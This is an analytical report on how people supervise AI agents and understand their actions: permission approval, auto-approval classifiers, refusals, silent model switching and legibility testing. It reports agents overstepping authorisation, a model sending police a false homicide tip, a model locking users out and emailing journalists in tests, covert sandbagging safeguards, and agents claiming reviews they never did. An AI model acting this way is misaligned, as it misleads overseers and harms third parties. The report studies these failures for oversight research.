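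Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Code may be easier to review because it already exists and a developer can return to it. Someone approving a command has to predict its effects while doing other work, and those effects may never appear in the code.

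Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers.

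One possible explanation is that experienced users rely on watching the agent instead of approving each step; 57% said they watched its output and intervened when necessary. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The developers still wanted agents to check in at certain points. If code was critical, in production or important for security, 65% wanted the agent to ask before changing it. When instructions were unclear, 57% wanted it to stop and ask. Developers tended to want check-ins for the kinds of problems they had already had. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted check-ins for ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the rest. Of those who had intervened because an agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it exceeded the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of the rest. But having stopped a risky command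 did not significantly predict wanting any particular check-in.

These answers are self-reports from a convenience sample that Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They discarded about two-thirds of the social-media responses that had passed their first checks, because people had finished the survey suspiciously fast. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible.

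Salerno and colleagues found similarly mixed habits. Among the 107 people who answered their questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky or unusual, which works only if the dangerous ones look that way.

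Some developers do keep close control. Huang and colleagues observed 13 professionals, nine of whom carefully reviewed every change. Two others rejected software packages that their agents tried to install. The developers were demonstrating their work to researchers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### What usage records show

Usage records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

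Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though an agent that runs without asking also gives people more to interrupt. In 17% of interruptions, people stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of them may have been unable to tell whether it was still working.

When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for approval in only 11% of cases. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). These figures are approximate because Claude classified the reasons.

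People approved nearly all the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive developer will approve 97% of requests if only three in 100 deserve rejection.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

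This is the most direct evidence that people approve without reading. It probably overstates the problem, because the testers' own projects were not at risk in the test environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

A decline would fit older research on warnings. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, in which changing the appearance of warnings reduced habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition. Varying how permission requests look might also help, but it could make it harder for people to recognise a request they have learned to take seriously. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Unlike the effect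 of false alarms in machines and vehicles, this inattention can develop even if every request is legitimate.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

If people approve almost every permission request, a developer of agents can have another AI model decide instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made this approach, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

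Auto mode sorts actions by risk. Reading files and editing files within the project go ahead without checks, because developers can review the edits afterwards. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over approval.

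The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these could mislead it. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't consented to the agent overwriting the project's history.

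In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. The company says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Automatic approval also makes it harder for a co-worker to infer what the developer knew. When an agent deletes shared records under manual approval, a colleague can at least assume that the developer saw a request. If a classifier approves the deletion instead, the developer may not know about it either. Even the settings may not show who approved an action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that when the user had selected "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an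 action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user.

Automatic approval also makes an agent's silence harder to interpret. In the earlier example of the silent database agent, the colleague assigned a probability of 0.40 to a crash and 0.30 to waiting for approval. Suppose automatic approval makes waiting for approval a tenth as likely and leaves the relative odds of the other explanations unchanged. The probability of a crash then rises to 0.55, and the probability of waiting for approval falls to 0.04. Colleagues will therefore be more inclined to assume a crash, but an agent that does stop for approval may have done so after several blocked actions and need urgent attention.

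A colleague's objections may also have less effect, because the classifier doesn't receive what tools return. If someone writes "Please don't touch the customer table" in the team channel and the agent reads it with a tool, the message won't reach the classifier. The classifier might still block a deletion, because auto mode has default rules against modifying shared resources that the agent didn't create.

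Coworkers can't easily learn one set of expectations for all agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy agents had, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Two agents on the same project may therefore behave differently before deleting something, depending on who started them. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams should agree on which actions need approval and who checks the effects.

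### How often to ask

Frequent check-ins catch mistakes before the agent builds on them, but each one interrupts somebody. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of check-ins as a scheduling problem. Its model estimates how likely each step is to be correct and how long a person takes to check the work, find a mistake and have the agent redo what followed. It then chooses the check-in times that minimise the expected total time.

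A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An agent takes 12 steps, each correct with probability p, and a person checks its work after every m steps. A check takes 10 seconds. If there is a mistake, the agent redoes everything from the first wrong step, at 20 seconds a step, and gets it right this time. The expected time for checking and redoing is:

$$T(m) = \frac{12}{m}\left[10 + 20\left(m - \frac{p(1-p^m)}{1-p}\right)\right]$$

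The fraction containing p is the expected number of correct steps before the first mistake, so the inner bracket is the number of steps to redo.

| When the person checks | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 144 s | 122 s |
| After every 2 steps | 95 s | 64 s |
| After every 4 steps | 84 s | 36 s |
| After every 6 steps | 91 s | 28 s |
| Only at the end | 121 s | 25 s |

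Checking every four steps is best with the less reliable agent, while checking only at the end is quickest with the more reliable one. Zhou and colleagues assumed that steps were 87.5% to 93% reliable, so a much better agent following their schedules would probably ask too often.

Forty-eight people tested the check-in schedules by supervising simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate check-ins reduced total time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

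This is good evidence for checking early in long tasks with an unreliable agent. It is weaker evidence about habituation, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six of the seven tasks contained a mistake. The model also measures only time. If the agent is about to delete records permanently, a check afterwards comes too late, however reliable the agent usually is.

When an agent asks for permission less often, people don't necessarily consider each request more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action individually. Another saw only the requests that an AI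 model passed on. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people using them blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. The group that decided on each action individually blocked 60%, and the group with the AI model blocked 54%. People using the rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups felt similarly in control.

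Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some of the "excessive" actions were also arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group allowed. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a permission system by how few prompts it shows or how much control people feel they have.

### Comparing the remedies

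Showing people what an action will do has the best experimental support, from the study by Hossain and colleagues. The survey by Wu and colleagues also supports this. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, though these developers may simply be more careful people. A command that sends an email or calls an outside service has no diff, so somebody would need to design an equivalent preview.

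The case for asking at natural boundaries in a task, such as before work begins, is less direct. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though many of those rejections may have been about preferences rather than danger. Catching mistakes early also saves time, which favours a check near the start. Neither result comes from comparing boundaries with other moments.

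The evidence for grouping requests is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that people spent 38% less time on each check when it covered a few recent steps instead of the whole task. But in Yan's experiment, standing rules that grouped actions by type failed to protect people. A request covering 20 commands could also hide the one that matters, as a long diff can.

Making actions reversible reduces the need to ask permission. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions and asked only before the irreversible ones would ask about four times. None of these studies tested whether such a policy prevents harm. An action that the user can undo may still harm a co-worker, for example one who needs a deleted table before it is restored.

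## Refusals, blocks and silent substitutions

A permission request leaves the decision to a person. When an AI system declines a task, the model or its developer has already decided, and people can respond sensibly only if they notice. Suppose the developer in the database case asks the agent to check whether an outsider could break into the new customer table. This is ordinary defensive work, but it looks much like preparing an attack. The system might decline in four ways:

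| How the system declines | What the developer sees | Likely conclusion | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal with a reason | "I won't write a working attack without proof that you own this server." | The check isn't done, and proof might help | Supply the proof |
| Open refusal without a reason | "I can't help with that." | The check isn't done, for some unknown reason | Reword the request or try another model |
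| Block by an outside filter | A short notice, a code or an empty reply | Something may have broken | Send the same request again |
| Silent substitution | A shallow report that lists no problems | The table is secure | Release the feature |

In a silent substitution, the person gets a weaker answer, a partial job or another model's work without being told. The last two columns are reasoned guesses, but they show why silent substitution is the most dangerous for co-workers. After an open refusal, the developer at least knows that someone still has to check the table. If a weaker check was silently substituted, the waiting colleague reads "security check complete" on the ticket and is even less likely than the developer to notice that the check was poor.

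An outside filter is a separate program, often a classifier, that screens what goes into or comes out of the main model. Software that receives its blocks can easily misread them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block reaches a developer's program as a normal response, not an error, with a code that marks it as a refusal and a label for the policy area. A program that ignores the code could treat the block as a finished answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar default in its software for testing models, which scores a refusal like any other output. A tester who sees only the score might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

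### How models refuse

Most written refusals are easy to recognise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another AI model to classify the 3,200 responses. The models declined 77% of the requests, and a filter blocked another 2%. Of the refusals, 90% stated outright that the model would not comply.

The reasons given for refusing varied more. In 70% of refusals the model called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, in 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its own rules, and in 1% it said it could not do the task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own.

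A developer may respond differently to each of these reasons. If told that an attack would be illegal, they may explain that they own the server. If told that company rules forbid all such work, they may look for another tool instead. Li and colleagues think the stated reason could affect whether people change their plans, distrust the model or just reword the request, but they studied the models' answers, not people's reactions. Most of their requests were also plainly unsafe, and a borderline one like the security check might get a vaguer answer.

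### Why people like partial help

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how 480 people in the United States reacted to chatbot responses. Each person read eight requests, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine having, and rated a prepared response on 7-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and transparency. The response was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with a related alternative, partial help or full help.

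People liked full help best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Partial help came second, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals, which did worst. Explanations and alternatives fell between these two. Whether the response matched people's expectations mattered most, and the motive made little difference.

The most popular way of declining was partial help, which Zheng and colleagues defined as an answer that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no stated refusal. This makes it a silent substitution, so the result is weaker support than it seems for giving people part of what they ask for. People also rated partial help positively for transparency, so they apparently found an answer designed to hide a refusal more open than an explicit refusal.

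Participants rated each answer immediately and never had to use it. Someone who relied on a vague answer and later found that the important part was missing might rate it differently. The study also had no condition that gave the same partial help and said what was missing. The refusal with an alternative came closest, but it offered different content, so its lower ratings don't show that people disliked being told about the gap.

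Other evidence also seems to show that a flat refusal is a poor choice. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joel Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than denials that included an explanation or redirected the person.

### The companies' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model that refuses should make its limits clear and suggest a safer alternative where it can. Explaining the refusal is often helpful, but if an explanation would be counterproductive or reveal privileged information, the model should simply state that it can't help.

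Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets its model withhold the reason for a refusal but not the refusal itself. It calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". The rule, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also forbids deceptive sandbagging, which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also sets a rule for products that other businesses build on Claude. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if not why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

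The partial help that people preferred in the experiment would break Anthropic's rule against sandbagging. But these rules govern what the model does, and a company can change the answer in other ways, such as filtering it or sending the request to a different model. OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

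### Switching to another model

In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that some of their messages were going to a model they had not selected. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reported that this happened in sensitive or emotional conversations, and that the replacement was called "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI confirmed the switching, and Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said it applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

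That offer helps only people who already suspect a switch. Somebody who has been confiding in one model and suddenly gets a different tone may reasonably think they said something wrong, or that the company changed the model they liked.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that requests resembling suspicious security work may go to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. At the time of publication, only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the switch, and OpenAI promised to add one to its other versions within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), an anonymous forum post from February, a user reported that Codex became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user searched the program's logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. One post can't show how common this was, but it does show that a person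 may have to search the logs to discover a switch.

The reason for a switch to a weaker model can be even harder to find than the switch itself. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account. A developer who asked to change a button's colour might then get the weaker model because of a security test the week before.

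A model switch can also have nothing to do with safety. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported in August that a smaller model had replaced the one they selected, without notice. The cause is unknown. People who know that companies reroute requests for safety may suspect a safeguard when the real cause is a fault.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

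Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers' work on the most advanced AI models. Fable 5 still handled requests about such work, for example designing systems for training large models, but Anthropic weakened it for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length the original documentation, which lists three methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. The documentation also stated that the safeguard would not be visible to the user.

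Anthropic had therefore published the policy, in a document of 319 pages, but concealed each use of it. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. With some invented numbers, we can work out what people should have concluded from a poor answer. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers are poor and that every weakened answer is. For a typical user, the chance that the safeguard caused a particular poor answer is:

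$$\frac{0.0003}{0.0003 + 0.9997 \times 0.05} \approx 0.006$$

The chance that the safeguard caused a given poor answer is about 0.6%, so hardly anyone would suspect it. But if an engineer builds training systems and the safeguard affects 30% of their requests, the chance is about 90%. That engineer would have good reason to suspect nearly every poor answer, including those that were ordinary mistakes.

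Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued it strengthened the case that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. People who learn of a concealed safety action may well assume a worse motive than the real one.

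Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard almost at once and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it, while an invisible one can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that the visible version might produce more false positives, so some honest users would lose access to the stronger model but would at least know it.

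### What a visible switch tells people

Flagged requests to Fable 5 now go to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a notice announces the switch and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays with the replacement until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

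Even with a notice, the cause may be unclear. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A developer who asks for a summary of a ticket may get a weaker model because a colleague attached a sample of attack code to it, and then search their own message for the problem. When developers use Anthropic's models through their own software, a replacement model's response doesn't include the policy area that made the original model decline, according to UK AISI's documentation. That information is available only if the request ends in a refusal.

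People also can't count on noticing a difference in quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of practical coding tasks, a safeguard was triggered and Claude Opus 4.8 finished the job. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with these safeguards and 88.0% without them, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. A colleague reviewing the finished code would have had little chance of telling which model wrote it.

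Style is also an unreliable clue, because the replacement model reads the earlier conversation and partly imitates it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that this imitation was strongest at the start of a reply and mostly faded within one or two turns, although a trace remained up to the twelfth. The switch may therefore be hardest to notice just after it happens. The study compared texts and did not test whether people noticed the switch.

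Software can detect a model switch better than people can. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a change in the counts can reveal a new model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a simulated switch in which the counts for five test messages matched the original model's exactly beforehand and differed by −7 to +23 tokens afterwards. But this method requires someone to record the original counts and keep sending test messages, which a colleague reading a shared document won't do.

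### Messages to people outside the workspace

An agent with a browser or an email account can also affect people who don't know it exists. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This was a failure in a test, not a safety action, but it shows how little a recipient can tell about a message from an agent.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on what went wrong. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

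A careful reader could have noticed that the page contained no description to match, but a real witness might have read one in a newspaper, and real witnesses are often vague. Nothing in the message showed that a machine had written it, that no person had asked for it, or that "I recall" described no real memory. A detective with an odd tip would probably consider a confused witness or a prankster, but not an AI company's test.

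The tip was marked as spam, which kept it from investigators but did not reveal its source. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that a model had also submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

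A genuine warning from an agent would be just as hard to judge. If the database agent emailed a customer to say that their records had been exposed, the customer might take it for a scam. It would help if the email said that an AI system sent it, who is responsible for it and how to confirm it. This would only work if the customer could check through a separate route, since a scammer can copy any label.

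The stakes are higher when an agent reports wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had command-line access, was told to take initiative and found evidence of serious misconduct by its users. It often acted drastically, for example by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Such a report would be a safety action because it is meant to prevent harm, but the agent may have seen only part of the evidence. A journalist who received it couldn't easily tell whether the agent had discovered a fraud or misread a test file.

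Claude's constitution says it should, for now, basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no established way to handle such reports. The last reason is partly a problem of legibility, because police and newspapers know how to question a human informant about what they saw but have little practice in questioning an AI agent.

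### When to withhold a reason

There are good reasons to leave some refusals unexplained. A detailed explanation can help people get around a safeguard, and in fields such as biology the harm could be enormous. Explanations can also breach privacy. If an agent tells a colleague that it can't share a file because the file concerns a disciplinary case, it has revealed that the case exists.

Unexplained blocks probably hurt mostly honest people. If malicious questions are rare, most of what even a good classifier blocks will be harmless, as with the robot sensor that guards against a rare danger. An honest researcher who isn't told the reason can't correct the misunderstanding, and may waste hours rewording a question that the system will never answer.

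A system can avoid much of this downside by revealing that it declined, and even the general subject, without revealing exactly what triggered the refusal. Anthropic does this when it labels a block with a policy area and warns professional biologists in advance that its Fable models don't suit their work. Although the label gives someone intent on misuse a little information, it lets honest people know whether to look for another tool.

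Hiding the refusal itself is much harder to justify. An attacker who doesn't know they have failed does have less reason to keep trying, though Fable 5's hidden safeguard lasted too briefly to show how much misuse that would prevent. But an honest developer who doesn't know the agent held back may release an insecure table, and the customers whose records are in it never had a chance to notice the refusal. Even when the agent can't give the team its reason, it can mark the security check as not done.

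## Testing whether co-workers can read a safety action

When an agent marks a security check as "not done", the mark helps only if the colleagues who see it understand it and hold back the release. Benchmarks for coding agents don't test this. Dong and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mostly score whether the finished code is correct and don't measure how well the agent communicates with people.

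### What to measure

Suppose the database agent has stopped before deleting the mismatched records, and the waiting colleague opens the half-moved table. A test of legibility should find out, in this order:

1. whether the colleague recognises that the agent stopped on purpose
2. how long this takes them
3. whether they give the right reason for the stop
4. whether they know what the agent will do next, such as resume by itself or wait for someone
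5. whether their own next action is correct.

The colleague's own action matters most because it causes the harm, but measuring it alone can be misleading. A colleague who mistakenly thinks the agent is still working will correctly leave the table alone at first, but may lose patience after an hour and finish the job by hand.

The test also has to include stops that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose 80% of people recognise a safety stop, but 60% also call a crash a safety stop. They can barely tell the two apart, but without the crash result, the 80% would look impressive. It's better to ask an open question first, because a list of answers may suggest an explanation people wouldn't have thought of.

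To measure how quickly co-workers read a safety action, researchers can record when they first respond, much as the tea-making study measured coordination time. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that when people correct a robot helps predict where they want it to go. But people also step in when nothing is wrong, so a fast response suggests they understood the action only if the response is also correct.

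Satisfaction ratings can't replace these measures. The distracted walkers in the hallway gave the robots similar ratings but moved differently around them, and the tea-makers rated legible motion as predictable after the event. Studies of language models show a similar gap between how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

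Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a person can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to new questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation is misleading, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

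*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed scoring explanations on precision and generality. An explanation is precise if the predictions people make from it match what the model does, and general if it also helps them predict the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the original. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a long answer, so in a test for agents, people would have to predict the kind of action instead. For example, they could predict whether the agent would also stop before deleting unmatched test data.

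Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried the method on 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700.

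Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but only very slightly. Participants always saw the explanation second, so looking at the question again may account for some of the change. Some persuasive explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some other workers, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

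When AI models made the predictions, they gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. But an AI model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would be around 50%. Testing explanations on AI models is inexpensive, but the results are a poor guide to what a colleague will understand.

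The same caution applies to the most encouraging result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Five other AI models made the predictions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

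$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation removes nine of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack.

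Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

### Generalising from one observed action

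A co-worker often sees an agent do one thing and gets no explanation for it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from such an observation. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

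For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed consistent patterns, so the researchers could train a model to predict them. They used it to compare people's expectations of eight language models with what those models could do. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight when a user needed to be only 50% sure before relying on a model, but worst when the user needed to be 99% sure, because people had expected its successes to extend further than they did.

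The differences at the 99% level were small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and all eight models are now old. But later work points to one reason people generalise badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices, and their predictions were closer to the choices people make than to GPT-4o's own.

Someone who sees an agent stop before a risky deletion may decide that it is careful in the way a person would be, and expect it to stop before overwriting records too. But the agent may have a rule about deleting and none about overwriting. The warehouse worker who saw a robot halt and concluded that it would stop for a person made a similar inference. A legibility test should therefore include a case in which a careful person would stop and the agent would not.

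### Reading an agent's log

A log records what the agent did step by step, so a colleague who reads it has to generalise less. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a new visual display of agents' logs with an existing one. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. The new display cut the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one participant's very low score with the old display explains part of the rise.

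These questions tested whether people could find information, and the quiz told them where to look. Judging whether the agent did its job properly is harder. *AgentStepper* (2026), a 12-participant study of a debugging tool, tests the two skills separately, with one task on understanding an agent's log and two on finding faults in the agent.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the harder skill in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent with an ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of those participants noticed.

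In the second experiment, the researchers added a short summary next to the full log, and people judged whether the agent's answer was right. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the gap.

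The third experiment compared an ordinary log with an improved display built around the checklist. Accuracy hardly changed, from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the log to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the improved display. But when people accepted a bad answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the improved display, compared with 3.64 with the log.

The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, ticking a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, whether or not it had. The database agent would have got a tick for its empty backup file.

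Participants in the second and third experiments had to imagine that they had given the agent its task. A co-worker who hadn't given the task would also have to find out what it was.

### When the clear reason is not the true one

Colleagues might understand an agent's message perfectly and still be wrong about the agent if the message is inaccurate about what the agent did or why.

Coding agents mostly describe their code changes accurately. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 changes that agents had proposed to public projects and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits. Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most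 common fault, found in 45% of them, was claiming a change that the agent had not made.

The 1.7% may be too low, because the automatic check missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched proposals and 80% of the others. The lower rate could mean that reviewers noticed the mismatches, but some of the mismatched proposals were unfinished work with placeholder text, which projects would probably have rejected anyway.

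Agents' reports of what they have checked are much less reliable. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent skipped some files, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. So in roughly half of all runs, the agent skipped files without saying so. In those runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

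The two results are compatible because anyone can compare a code change with the agent's description of it, but a file the agent never opened looks the same as one it read carefully. Many safety actions are checks that, like reading a file, leave little evidence in the workspace, so colleagues have the most reason to doubt an agent's reports of these actions.

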